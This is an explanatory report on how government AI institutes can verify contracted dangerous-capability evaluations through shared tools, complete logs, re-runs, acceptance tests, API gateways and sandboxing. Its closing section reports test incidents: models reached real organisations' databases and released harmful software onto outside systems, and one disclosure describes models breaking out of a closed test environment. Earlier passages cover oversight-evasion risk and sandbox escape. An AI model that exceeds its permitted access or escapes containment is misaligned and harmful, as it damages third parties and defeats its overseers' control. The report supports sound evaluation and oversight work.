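# How government AI institutes can check contracted AI evaluations: shared tools, logs, re-runs and reviews

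## What governments buy from evaluation contractors, and the ways to check it

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. It consists of test items, instructions, and a rule for scoring the answers. Governments are particularly interested in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to produce a biological weapon. These are skills that could help a person, or the model acting alone, do serious harm.

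The public bodies that test for such skills include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. These institutes do part of the work with their own staff and buy the rest from contractors, which are companies and non-profits that build evaluations, run them on models, or both. An institute that buys a result has to decide how far to trust it, and may have little time to do so before the developer releases the model.

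### One test item, from instruction to score

In an invented example, a contractor tests a new model on 40 items that involve attacks on computer systems. The model attempts each item five times, for a total of 200 attempts, or "runs". The contractor reports that 60 runs (30%) succeeded, and the institute has ten working days to review the result.

Suppose that one of the 40 items concerns a small web server with a security flaw. A file on the server contains a secret string of characters. A run then goes as follows:

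1. The model receives its instruction, which is to find a way into the server and submit the secret string. It also receives a list of tools, for instance one that executes commands on a Linux machine.
2. The model writes a tool call, perhaps a command that lists the services on the server.
3. The scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated turns, executes the command and returns the output. The command takes effect only inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment.
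4. The model reads the output and tries something else. This loop may go round dozens of times.
5. The model submits a string, or it reaches a limit on time or turns and the run stops.
6. The scorer, here a few lines of code, compares the submitted string with the right one and records a success or a failure.

Institutes and contractors can use existing software for this, such as *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the test items, called "samples", typically as a table with one column for the prompt and another for the right answer or grading guidance. The solver produces a response to each prompt. The simplest solver just calls the model and collects the output, while a more elaborate one is a full scaffold with tools. The scorer judges the response. Inspect can also run code that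 the model writes in a sandbox and repeat each item several times (users call the repetitions "epochs").

When an evaluation ends, Inspect writes a log file that records the evaluation's settings, messages, tool calls, scores and errors. The part of the log that shows one run step by step is called the transcript. Anyone with the file can open the transcript in a viewer.

A scorer can do more than compare two strings. The items in AISI's introductory example are short stories. In one, Chloe moves a pair of boots from the bathtub to the pantry, and the model has to say where the boots were at the beginning. A model may answer in several sentences, so the example uses a language model as the judge. An evaluation of laboratory knowledge with long written answers may also need a language model as judge, and the judge can make mistakes too.

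A success rate leaves out nearly all of this. If the web server in the invented item never started, every command would return an error and the scorer would record a failure, which would look the same in the summary as a failure by a model without the skill. The summary also hides how the successes are spread across the items. A model that solved 12 items on all five attempts and never solved the other 28 would have 60 successes in 200 runs. So would a model that solved 20 items once and the other 20 twice, and that model would have solved every item at least once. The difference matters to an institute that worries about attackers who can try as often as they like, and the institute needs the log to tell which pattern occurred.

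### What the institutes have bought

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that houses AISI, publishes notices of the contracts it awards. In September 2024 it hired Pattern Labs, an AI security firm, on a nine-month contract worth £459,000. Pattern Labs had to supply a plan for a comprehensive suite of evaluations, the questions themselves, advice on how to use them, and arguments that the suite was comprehensive and the questions robust (DSIT, 2024).

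A month later, DSIT awarded Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which placed an administrator between AISI and the people who write the tests. The aim was "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). The contract ran for little more than five months, to the end of March 2025, but the notice did not come out until October of that year. It gives a single total, without separating administration costs from the money for the test writers, and does not name the writers.

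Chemistry and biology evaluations need a different kind of supplier. Under DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte receives £950,000 to develop questions or tasks, write grading rubrics, grade answers with human experts, and provide expert baselines, which are the scores of human specialists on comparable work. Three firms bid, and price is the only award criterion in the notice, so AISI has more reason to check the quality of the work it receives.

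The largest of these British contracts dates from 1 July 2025. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records an award of £5 million to Rethink Priorities UK, twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million. DSIT received 18 tenders, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. This time quality counted for 70% of the decision and price for 20%.

The European Commission bundled its purchases into a single tender, which it opened in May 2025, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value at €9,080,000. In the notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission divided the work into six lots. Five concern particular risks:

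- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control, where a model evades human oversight
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

The winners of these five lots hold workshops on how harm could occur, build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, and adapt existing public evaluations to the same framework. They carry out larger studies on request, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies (measurements of how much a model helps people with a task). The sixth lot covers an interface on which the AI Office can run many kinds of benchmark, especially those where a model acts over many steps.

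Errors in these evaluations can have serious consequences. The EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models and the Commission to ask a developer for safety measures or restrict a model's availability. A developer facing such a restriction has a strong reason to challenge the evaluation used to justify it.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the CBRN lot for three years. Its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported loss-of-control contracts with EquiStamp, Epoch AI and METR, a Berkeley non-profit that has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risk with TNO, Algorithm Audit and others until the end of 2028. Public announcements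 are less clear about who won the lots on cyber offence and on the interface.

Staff numbers partly explain why the Commission buys so much. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. A unit of that size would struggle to keep its own specialists in virology, network attacks and manipulation. The Commission also plans to buy more. In July 2026 it announced a call for an EU evaluation capacity that will cover cybersecurity, and it expects the capacity to operate in 2027.

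Less information is public about US contracts. SecureBio (2026) describes its European work as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from CAISI, but does not give the value or date of the CAISI contract.

### Who vouches for the work

AISI has published a standard for the evaluation code that outsiders submit to it. Institutes have otherwise published very little about how they check contractors. DSIT's notices for Pattern Labs, Smarter Society, Deloitte and Rethink Priorities contain nothing about log audits, repeat runs or any other test of delivered results. The Commission's tender requires a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments, but the contractors are to write them.

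Where quality control is mentioned, the supplier mostly does it. Pattern Labs argues that its own questions are robust. SecureBio does quality assurance on the biological evaluations it delivers to the Commission. AISI, however, gives Deloitte detailed guidance for each deliverable, which may prevent faults but will not find those that still occur.

DSIT has paid at least once for an outside review of AISI's own risk assessment methods. SaferAI received £63,542.92 for the review, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). The AI Office is working on requirements for the independence and qualifications of external evaluators. The European Commission connects that work with the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, under which developers use external evaluations to show that they comply. These evaluations are separate from the work of the AI Office's own contractors.

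An award notice is a summary, and the contract behind it may set strict conditions for accepting the work, so none of this proves that the institutes take results on trust. But an outsider cannot learn from these documents which checks an institute makes or how often contractors fail them.

An institute that wants a second organisation to check the first may find that the best candidates already work with the contractor, because several organisations hold more than one role. SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods and is a partner in the CBRN consortium. EquiStamp works on both the CBRN and the loss-of-control contracts, and FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on harmful manipulation. The 18 tenders for the Rethink Priorities contract suggest that the field is wider than these winners, though a bid is weak evidence of the bidder's skill.

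### Where faults can hide

The way an institute divides the work with its contractor determines what it can see for itself. The notices point to three arrangements. The faults described here are based on how evaluations generally work, and there is no public evidence that they occurred under any of these contracts.

In one arrangement, used in the Pattern Labs contract, the contractor builds the test and the institute runs it. The institute has the logs from its own machines, so it can check them for problems during the runs. Faults in the test items are harder to detect. An item may list a wrong answer, or be impossible to solve because a file is missing. It may contain a shortcut that lets a model reach the secret string without exploiting the flaw it is meant to test. Its text may have been on the internet for years, allowing a model to succeed from memory.

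In the invented case, if five of the 40 items have no solution, 25 of the 200 runs were bound to fail. The model succeeded in 60 of the other 175, or about 34%, but a reader would have no reason to suspect a fault from the reported 30% alone.

In another arrangement, the contractor both builds the test and runs it. FAR.AI says it will provide the AI Office with both benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The test items can still have all the same faults, and there can also be faults in how the test is run. The contractor may have tested an earlier version of the model than the one due for release. It may have counted crashed runs as failures, or repeated a batch after a bug and reported only the second result. It may have set a low limit on turns to save money. All of this can happen without dishonesty, and the government can't see any of it if the contractor delivers a report with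 a percentage in it and keeps the log to itself. The Rethink Priorities contract may also be of this kind, but DSIT's wording, "high quality research and evaluations", doesn't make clear who runs what.

Contractors can also supply people, as Deloitte does, and the doubt is then about human judgement. One expert may give credit for a half-finished laboratory plan that another would fail. If the participants in a baseline study know less than their qualifications suggest, or don't try very hard, the model looks stronger by comparison than it is. The institute can learn little about these problems from a spreadsheet of grades unless the graders also had to write down their reasons. A faulty rubric can keep causing errors, because the institute may go on using it for every later model.

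A single contract can mix these arrangements. The Commission's risk lots include private evaluation tools, which the AI Office could run itself, and on-demand studies, which the contractor carries out from start to finish.

### Five checks and their cost

An institute has roughly five ways to check a contracted evaluation, listed below with the cheapest first. The list is based on what evaluation software records and how evaluators examine their own work, not on any institute's published procedure.

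1. Recompute the scores. This answers the question of whether the reported figure follows from the recorded runs. In the invented case an analyst opens the log and looks for 40 items, five runs of each, and 60 successes. She can also re-score, which means applying the scorer again to the recorded runs without running the tested model. The work takes hours and needs no access to the model.
2. Read the transcripts. The question here is whether the successes and failures mean what the scores suggest: whether the model really exploited the flaw, and whether the server was working when it failed. If a specialist needs half an hour for each transcript (an assumption, for the sake of scale), 200 of them take 100 hours, which is more than one person has in ten working days. The institute must choose a selection or use scanners, programs that search transcripts for a stated fault and are often language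 models themselves.
3. Re-run some of the items. A spot re-run, in which the institute runs a selection of the contractor's items afresh, shows whether the result comes back on other machines and in other hands. For this the institute needs access to the model, the items in working order, the sandbox files and a budget for computing.
4. Review the elicitation. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing power or training. The question is whether 30% is what the model can do or only what this contractor got out of it. A poor scaffold can survive every cheaper check. The numbers add up, the transcripts show genuine failures, and a re-run with the same scaffold gives about 30% again.
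5. Build a separate test. Forty items may all be sound and still be a bad measure of the danger, for example because they all involve web servers. To find out, somebody else has to measure the same capability with different items. Pattern Labs' nine months and £459,000 give some idea of the price.

The order is approximate. Looking at the scaffold's settings may take an afternoon, while re-running a few very long tasks may cost more than a modest attempt at better elicitation. The separate test is the only check that an institute has to prepare before the contractor's report arrives, because in ten working days it can only use a test it already owns. This is one good reason for the Commission to want evaluation tools that are private to it.

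How useful each check is also depends on what the contractor did. An institute that runs the test itself already has the log and a fresh result, so it would learn little about the contractor by recomputing and re-running. Its time is better used examining the items and how hard it pushed the model. Where the contractor supplied graders, the grades are in doubt, and running the model again does not check them. A second group of experts has to grade some of the same answers without seeing the original grades. In the invented case, the contractor wrote the 40 items, ran them and counted the successes, so all five questions are open when the institute receives the report.

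## Setting the terms of delivery: a common framework and acceptance tests

An institute can re-run only what it has received as working code. If the contract in the invented case asks for a report on the model's cyber skills, the contractor can fulfil it by sending a document that gives the 30% figure. If the contract asks only for "the code", the institute may receive a folder of scripts that ran on one engineer's machine and need a server that no longer exists. An analyst could spend several of her ten working days getting those scripts to run. The institute therefore has to prepare most of its checks when it writes the contract, long before it has a model to test.

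The contract can specify the form of the delivery, usually by naming a software framework. It can also include an acceptance test, a check the delivery must pass before the institute accepts and pays for it. The same contract should also set out rights of access to the model and the logs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has offered payment on these terms at least once. In late 2024 it opened a bounty programme for tests of autonomous capabilities. Applicants first submitted a design. If AISI accepted it, they received £2,000 for computing costs and built the test. AISI promised full payment only for finished work that met its criteria, and put that payment at £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. Anyone who wanted to sell AISI a scaffold had to deliver it in Inspect's format.

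### What AISI requires of a submitted test

The bounty programme referred applicants to a written standard. In it, Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set out what a test must contain before AISI adds it to its suite for autonomous systems. The requirements are as follows:

1. **Framework.** The submitter builds the test with Inspect.
2. **Layout.** The code follows AISI's template, with fixed places for the description, the notes for future maintainers, the machine-readable metadata and the files that go into the sandbox. The description must include a "canary string", a unique code that helps people find out whether the test has ended up in a model's training data.
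3. **Automated checks.** A program checks the formatting of the code and whether its functions declare what type of data they take and return.
4. **Scoring.** The scorer works without any manual grading.
5. **Proof that someone can solve it.** The submitter supplies an Inspect log in which a human or a leading model completes at least one test item. If the test has distinct categories, AISI wants one such log for each.
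6. **Reading the logs.** The submitter also runs the test on a leading model and reads the logs by hand, looking for failed calls to the model, broken tools and anything else that would hold the model back.
7. **Unit tests.** These are small programs that check one part of the code in isolation. AISI requires them for every custom tool and scorer. If the test fetches data from elsewhere, a further check has to confirm that the data arrives.
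8. **Safety.** The test may not encourage the model to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, so the submitter has to simulate dangerous steps or test parts of them.
9. **Review.** The submitter gets the automated checks to pass in a private copy of the template and invites a reviewer from AISI. Once the reviewer approves the code, AISI moves the test into its own private collection and takes over the maintenance.

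Most of these requirements make later checking easier. A fixed layout helps an analyst find files, and an automatic scorer lets her re-score 200 runs without an expert. But the scoring rule would exclude much biology and chemistry work, such as the answers that Deloitte's experts grade for AISI, so an institute can't copy the standard into every contract.

If the 40 invented items fall into four categories, four logs are enough to meet the proof-of-solvability requirement, even though they don't show that the other 36 items can be solved. The manual reading in step 6 may catch some of the unsolvable items, but it is done by the same person who wrote the test.

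Black and colleagues also recommend, but do not require, several other practices. Submitters should pin all the software the test depends on by naming one exact version of each piece. They should add an end-to-end test that runs at least one item from start to finish, ideally with scripted replies in place of a live model. The model's decisions and actions should be easy to follow in the log. Other recommendations include a plain pass-or-fail score, a setup without manual steps, and advice from an expert on how a professional would approach the task.

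If an institute plans to re-run a test, pinned software versions matter more than tidy formatting, and the contract should require them. Suppose a test item includes a web server with a flaw that its makers fix between the contractor's run in March and the institute's re-run in April. If the contractor's code installs the latest version, the model attacks a vulnerable server in March and a patched one in April. The results differ, and the institute may spend days looking for the reason in the wrong place.

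### Why the tests need testing

Re-running a faulty test repeats its error. Suppose the institute re-runs ten of the 40 items, five times each, and two of the ten have no solution. The contractor recorded no successes in ten runs on those two items. The institute also gets none in ten, so its results seem to confirm the contractor's.

Irregular, which builds evaluations for governments, says in *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* that people have written comparatively little about how to assess evaluations. Nobody has published the fault rate of contracted government tests. The nearest evidence comes from public benchmarks that their makers or users later audited.

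SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug report. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed the ones they found faulty. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a new group of engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified every issue they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

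The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the model was given a description of only one.

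OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, where faults are likely to be more common, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole set. But three experts had approved each of the 500 problems, and even if the 362 unaudited ones had no faults, 82 of the 500, or 16%, would still be faulty.

Faults can also inflate a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and linked it to a particular release of the software. The model had evidently seen the material in training.

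OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, while engineers working in parallel, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two groups differed most over tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Leading models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, some of their passes must have been on broken tasks.

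FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI, also contained many errors. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary by the news aggregator backlist. That ranking could be enough for a customer choosing between two models, but an institute that wants to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs accurate scores.

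A cyber item with a secret string is simpler to score than a programming problem, so its fault rate may be lower. But these benchmarks had far more expert attention than 40 items from a single contractor are likely to get.

### Acceptance tests that would find such faults

The acceptance test that takes the least effort is to run a known solution. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends a "gold solver", a script that submits the right answer or runs the right sequence of commands to check whether the scorer accepts it. In the invented case, a gold solver for each item would expose a server that never starts, a missing file or a wrong answer in the key.

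It would have done little about the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. Every problem there came with its original human-written fix, and the tests accept that fix because they were part of the same code change. To catch such tests, somebody has to attempt the item knowing only what the model will know. AISI's requirement for a log of a completed item provides this more demanding check if the person who completed the item didn't write it.

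To catch scorers that are too lenient, the contractor can supply wrong or half-finished solutions, which the scorer must reject. For the web server item, a half-finished solution might be a run that finds the flaw but never reads the file.

The fresh attempts take the most time. If a specialist needs half a day for each item (an assumption), 40 items take 20 working days. The institute can have a strong existing model try all the items first and give the specialist only those it never solves, which is roughly how OpenAI chose its 138 problems. The model's successes also need checking, in case it found a shortcut.

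### What happened when Inspect Evals enforced such rules

Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests written for Inspect, has tried to enforce rules of this kind on a large scale. Until May 2026, anyone adding a test had to satisfy its *Evaluation Checklist*, which required a summary of the test's quality, a report on whether the test measured what its name implied, and an analysis of the transcripts for each model tried. For large tests, a random sample of 100 transcripts was enough. A human maintainer then reviewed the code.

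By then the collection had more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers gave up. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons. All the tests were in one software package, so pinning a version for one test could conflict with another. Thorough quality checks on every submission also caused "unreasonable amounts of friction" for contributors.

Since 8 May 2026, authors have kept new tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register. Under the Inspect Evals user guide, each entry must point to one exact version of the code. Anthropic's Claude then checks that the test has a dataset and a scorer, that the description fits the code, and that the code does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. A maintainer can waive Claude's objections. None of these checks establishes that the test items have solutions or that the scorer marks answers correctly.

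The rules for changing the older tests remain stricter. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* calls for unit tests, a trial run on a few items, and a new version number whenever a change could affect the results. Contributors may use AI to write code, but a human has to review and test it.

An institute can reasonably demand the requirements that the Inspect Evals maintainers had to drop, because its contractors are paid, while the maintainers depended on volunteers, who can leave if the checklist is too long. The institute should also avoid clauses like "compatible with Inspect" or "listed in the register", which a worthless test could satisfy.

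Some of the smaller rules in *Best Practices for Evaluations* are worth copying too. Every item should have a permanent identifier, so that "item 17" is the same item for the institute and the contractor. Evaluation authors should have a capable model attempt the task before setting a turn or time limit. When they use a language model as a judge to compare systems, they should first check its scores against 50 to 100 ratings from humans or a stronger judge.

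### From a working test to a result

AISI's standard applies only until AISI takes over the test. It has no rules for a contractor that also runs the test and reports a figure, as the contractor in the invented case does.

Broader guidance has begun to appear from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary guidance, written mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including outside evaluators. NIST also asked for comments from procurement specialists and others who read the results. According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the recommendations include writing down what the evaluation should measure, reporting uncertainty along with the score, and thinking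 hard before giving a model internet access, because it may look up the answers. NIST's *New Report* introduced a separate publication on statistical models for such evaluations.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a more specific text, *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft and addresses outside evaluators directly. The Network's ten members are the EU and nine countries, including the UK and the US. Under its guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and any judging model, and record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the code and all the settings. Each log should be labelled as coming from debugging, development or the final test. Evaluators who adjust prompts to improve performance should do so on different items from those used for the reported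 score.

However, the Network's document leaves out much of what the invented contractor does. It does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes tests in which a model uses tools over many steps, although the Network notes that many of the practices apply to those tests too.

A contract for results would therefore need terms that neither AISI's standard nor the Network's guidance supplies in full. The terms suggested here are inferred from those documents and from the ways a contractor's figure can be misleading. The contractor should hand over the logs of every run it made on the test, including crashed runs and repeated batches, because labels are of little use on an incomplete set. The parties should agree before testing how to count a crashed run and what counts as a success. Otherwise the contractor makes those decisions after seeing which choice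 gives the neater figure. The contract should also require the contractor to correct faults at its own cost and to stay available during the ten days, because an answer to a question about a strange log is of little use after that period ends.

### One framework or several

An institute that follows AISI in requiring Inspect is asking for a tool many evaluators already use. UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new evaluations on it. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other government institutions have also adopted it. AISI is promoting its own product and chose the testimonials, but replacing a working in-house system takes considerable work, and Apollo is unlikely to have done it as a favour to AISI.

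With one framework, the institute has one log format, one viewer and one set of scanners, so an analyst who has learned to audit one contractor can audit the next. It is also easy to pin the exact version of the test code to run, as the example configuration in METR's *Running Evaluations* does.

The most serious objection is that if the contractor and the institute run the same software, a bug in it distorts both results in the same way, so the re-run can't reveal it. Arcadia Impact, the organisation that managed Inspect Evals for AISI, described problems of this sort in a 2025 funding appeal. An update to software from Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, had stopped some evaluations from working. Other changes could make a test behave differently without anyone noticing. Users trusted some of the tests so little that they each repeated the quality checks themselves. Arcadia had asked users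 for feedback the same month and heard from six people at AISI and two at CAISI.

Most of these faults lay in the individual tests or in outside software, so a different framework would have had them too. Pinned versions deal with the updates. A bug in Inspect itself is harder to rule out. Two precautions are to count the successes with a short script that doesn't use Inspect's scoring code, and to keep a few tests that run on separate software. Letting every contractor use its own framework would not help much unless somebody ran the same items on two frameworks and compared the results.

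Conversion also costs money. A biology firm with good questions but no software engineers may struggle to deliver an Inspect package, and a contractor with its own system must rewrite its tests. Rewriting may introduce mistakes, so that the institute accepts a slightly different test from the one the contractor validated. Adapters can reduce the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests for Inspect, includes many that run through `inspect_harbor`, a Meridian Labs package that makes tasks from another registry available in Inspect. Where the contractor has to rewrite tests, the institute can pay for the work openly and ask the contractor to run a few items in both versions and explain any differences.

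Inspect Evals, the collection of tests, also depends on a small number of maintainers. Arcadia asked AISI to raise its capacity for the collection from 1.5 full-time posts to 3, but got only 1.2. Private donors filled the gap with $50,000. More recently, UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) announced that the project accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. The framework underneath is in better shape, with more than 240 contributors, though that count doesn't show how many of them could repair its core. Because the code is open, an institute with engineers to spare can keep its own copy and fix it if AISI stops maintaining it, but this is a weak safeguard for other institutes.

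Governments themselves have not settled on a single framework. The Network's guidance names both Inspect and Moonshot, a framework from Singapore. On balance, the argument for a common format is strong at delivery and much weaker during development. A contractor can develop its tests in any software, as long as the delivered tests run in Inspect and their logs open there. If conversion would damage a test, the institute can grant an exception and ask for the contractor's own software and documentation of its log format.

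### A model list of deliverables

In the invented case, the contract could require the contractor to deliver the tests six weeks before it gets access to the model, and the results on the first of the institute's ten working days. The list below is a suggestion that combines AISI's standard, the Network's guidance and the lessons of the benchmark audits. No institute is known to use it.

| Due | The contractor delivers | Before accepting it, the institute |
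|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before access | 40 items as Inspect code, with permanent identifiers, pinned versions and all sandbox files | installs everything on a clean machine, using only the written instructions, and starts all 40 sandboxes |
| Six weeks before access | For each item, one correct solution and one incomplete solution | runs all 80 and confirms that the scorer passes the 40 correct ones and fails the 40 others |
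| Six weeks before access | For each item, a log of a model or a person (not the author) solving it from the instructions alone, or an expert's written explanation of why nobody has yet | picks several items, unsolved ones first, and has its own specialist attempt them |
| Six weeks before access | Unit tests for custom tools and scorers, and an end-to-end test | runs them |
| Six weeks before access | A statement of where each item came from and whether any of it is public | searches for the text of the items online |
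| Before the first run | A written rule for counting successes, crashes and repeated runs | agrees to it or changes it |
| Day 1 | Logs of the 200 reported runs and of every other run on these items, with labels for their purpose | opens them and checks that the set is complete |
| Day 1 | The exact model version, provider, safeguards, code version, and limits on turns, time and computing | compares them with the logs |
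| Day 1 | The scaffold's code, with a record of the settings the contractor tried and dropped | runs one item with it |
| Day 1 | The report, with 60 successes in 200 runs and a range of uncertainty | recomputes the figure |

The institute can hold back part of the fee for each of the two deliveries, but testing early matters at least as much as the money. If the institute discovers six weeks before the model arrives that five items have no solution, the contractor can repair them, and the model is tested on 40 working items. If the institute discovers this on day eight, it can do little more than leave the five out of the count.

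## Deciding where the tests run and who may see the model and the logs

The contractor in the invented case ran its tests on its own machines. On the first of the ten days, the institute receives the logs of 200 runs, all written by the contractor's software. If the contractor did another 60 runs and left them out, the institute can't tell from these logs. It needs a record that the contractor did not write, and whether one exists depends on where the tests ran.

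### Who holds the key and who writes the log

Testers usually reach an unreleased model over the internet, using a secret key from the developer. Anyone with the key can run the model, and the machine running Inspect produces the log. No institute is known to have published rules on where to keep the key and the log, so the comparison below is inferred from how the software works.

| Where the tests run | Who holds the key | Who writes the log | What the institute can check alone |
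|---|---|---|---|
| On the contractor's systems | The contractor | The contractor's copy of Inspect | Whether the figure follows from the logs, and what the transcripts show |
| On the institute's platform, where the contractor's staff work as guests | The institute | The institute's copy of Inspect, with settings the contractor chose | The same, plus the number of runs, the model version and the network settings |
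| On the institute's platform, with the institute's own staff running the contractor's code | The institute | The institute's copy of Inspect | Everything about how the tests ran, but not whether the contractor's specialists would have got more out of the model |

A contractor works fastest on its own systems because its engineers know the tools. As a check on the contractor, the institute could ask the developer how many calls to the model were made with the contractor's key. But the developer would have to agree, and it has an interest in the result.

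Having the institute run everything is the safest choice for secrecy because the contractor gets no access to the model, but it can weaken the test. Suppose the new model formats its tool calls in a way that the scaffold doesn't recognise. The contractor's engineers might fix that in an hour if they could see the errors, but the institute's staff have to find the fault in code they didn't write, with ten days available.

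Guest access avoids this problem but creates others. The institute must set up accounts, vet the contractor's staff and teach them an unfamiliar system. The contractor must put its scaffold on a government machine, where the institute can read it. A firm that sells its scaffolds to other clients may refuse or raise its price.

### A record the contractor did not write

An institute can get some of the benefit of its own platform without moving the contractor onto it. The UK AI Security Institute's Engineering Playbook (June 2026), a guide to the infrastructure behind its evaluations, describes the necessary parts. Two of its five layers matter most here. The Isolate layer covers how to run tests safely, with containment that matches the risk. The Connect layer is a gateway between researchers and the companies whose models they call, and it lets an organisation audit the calls and control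 their cost.

AISI's announcement presents the gateway as a tool for an organisation's own researchers, but it could serve for contractors too. In the invented case it might work like this:

1. The developer gives its key to the institute, which stores it in the gateway.
2. The contractor gets a separate password for the gateway, which the institute can cancel at any time.
3. The contractor's scaffold sends each message for the model to the gateway. The gateway records the message, passes it on, and records the reply.
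4. After the tests, an analyst compares the gateway's record with the contractor's logs.

Suppose an average run takes 50 calls to the model. The 200 reported runs would then account for about 10,000 calls. If the gateway recorded 13,000, the contractor has to explain the other 3,000, which is enough for 60 more runs. They may come from debugging, a batch that crashed, or a batch with an inconvenient result. The analyst can ask about them on day 1, without having to look for signs of an altered log.

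A gateway that stores the full text of each call would also hold most of the transcript, including the output of the model's commands, because the scaffold sends that output back with the next call. It would not record the score or anything that happens in the sandbox but isn't reported to the model. It also can't stop a program in the sandbox from contacting the outside world, because that traffic doesn't pass through the gateway.

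The sandbox has to control that traffic. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the tested model requests. This also helps protect the log, because a model that takes over everything inside the sandbox still hasn't reached the program that writes the log. However, AISI considers an attack on Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox a possible future risk.

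The toolkit offers three ways to build a sandbox. Docker Compose runs several containers, which provide light isolation because their programs share the host computer's operating system. The Kubernetes plugin manages larger sets of containers and starts or stops them as needed. For high-risk tests, the Proxmox plugin provides virtual machines, each of which imitates a whole computer and is harder to break out of than a container. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt these tools, so an institute can require them without asking for anything unusual.

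AISI's guidance divides isolation into three questions: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the model can reach over the network. An institute should ask for an answer to each, because a strong virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the tester's computer but not the other computers the model can reach.

### Tests that reached real organisations

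In 2026, several tests went wrong because of problems with network access. The first public account of a contractor's failure was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic's prompt had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had noticed. Across six runs, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In four of those runs, a model reached a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 outside systems.

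The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them in late July, when it searched 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which models broke out of a closed test environment. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything.

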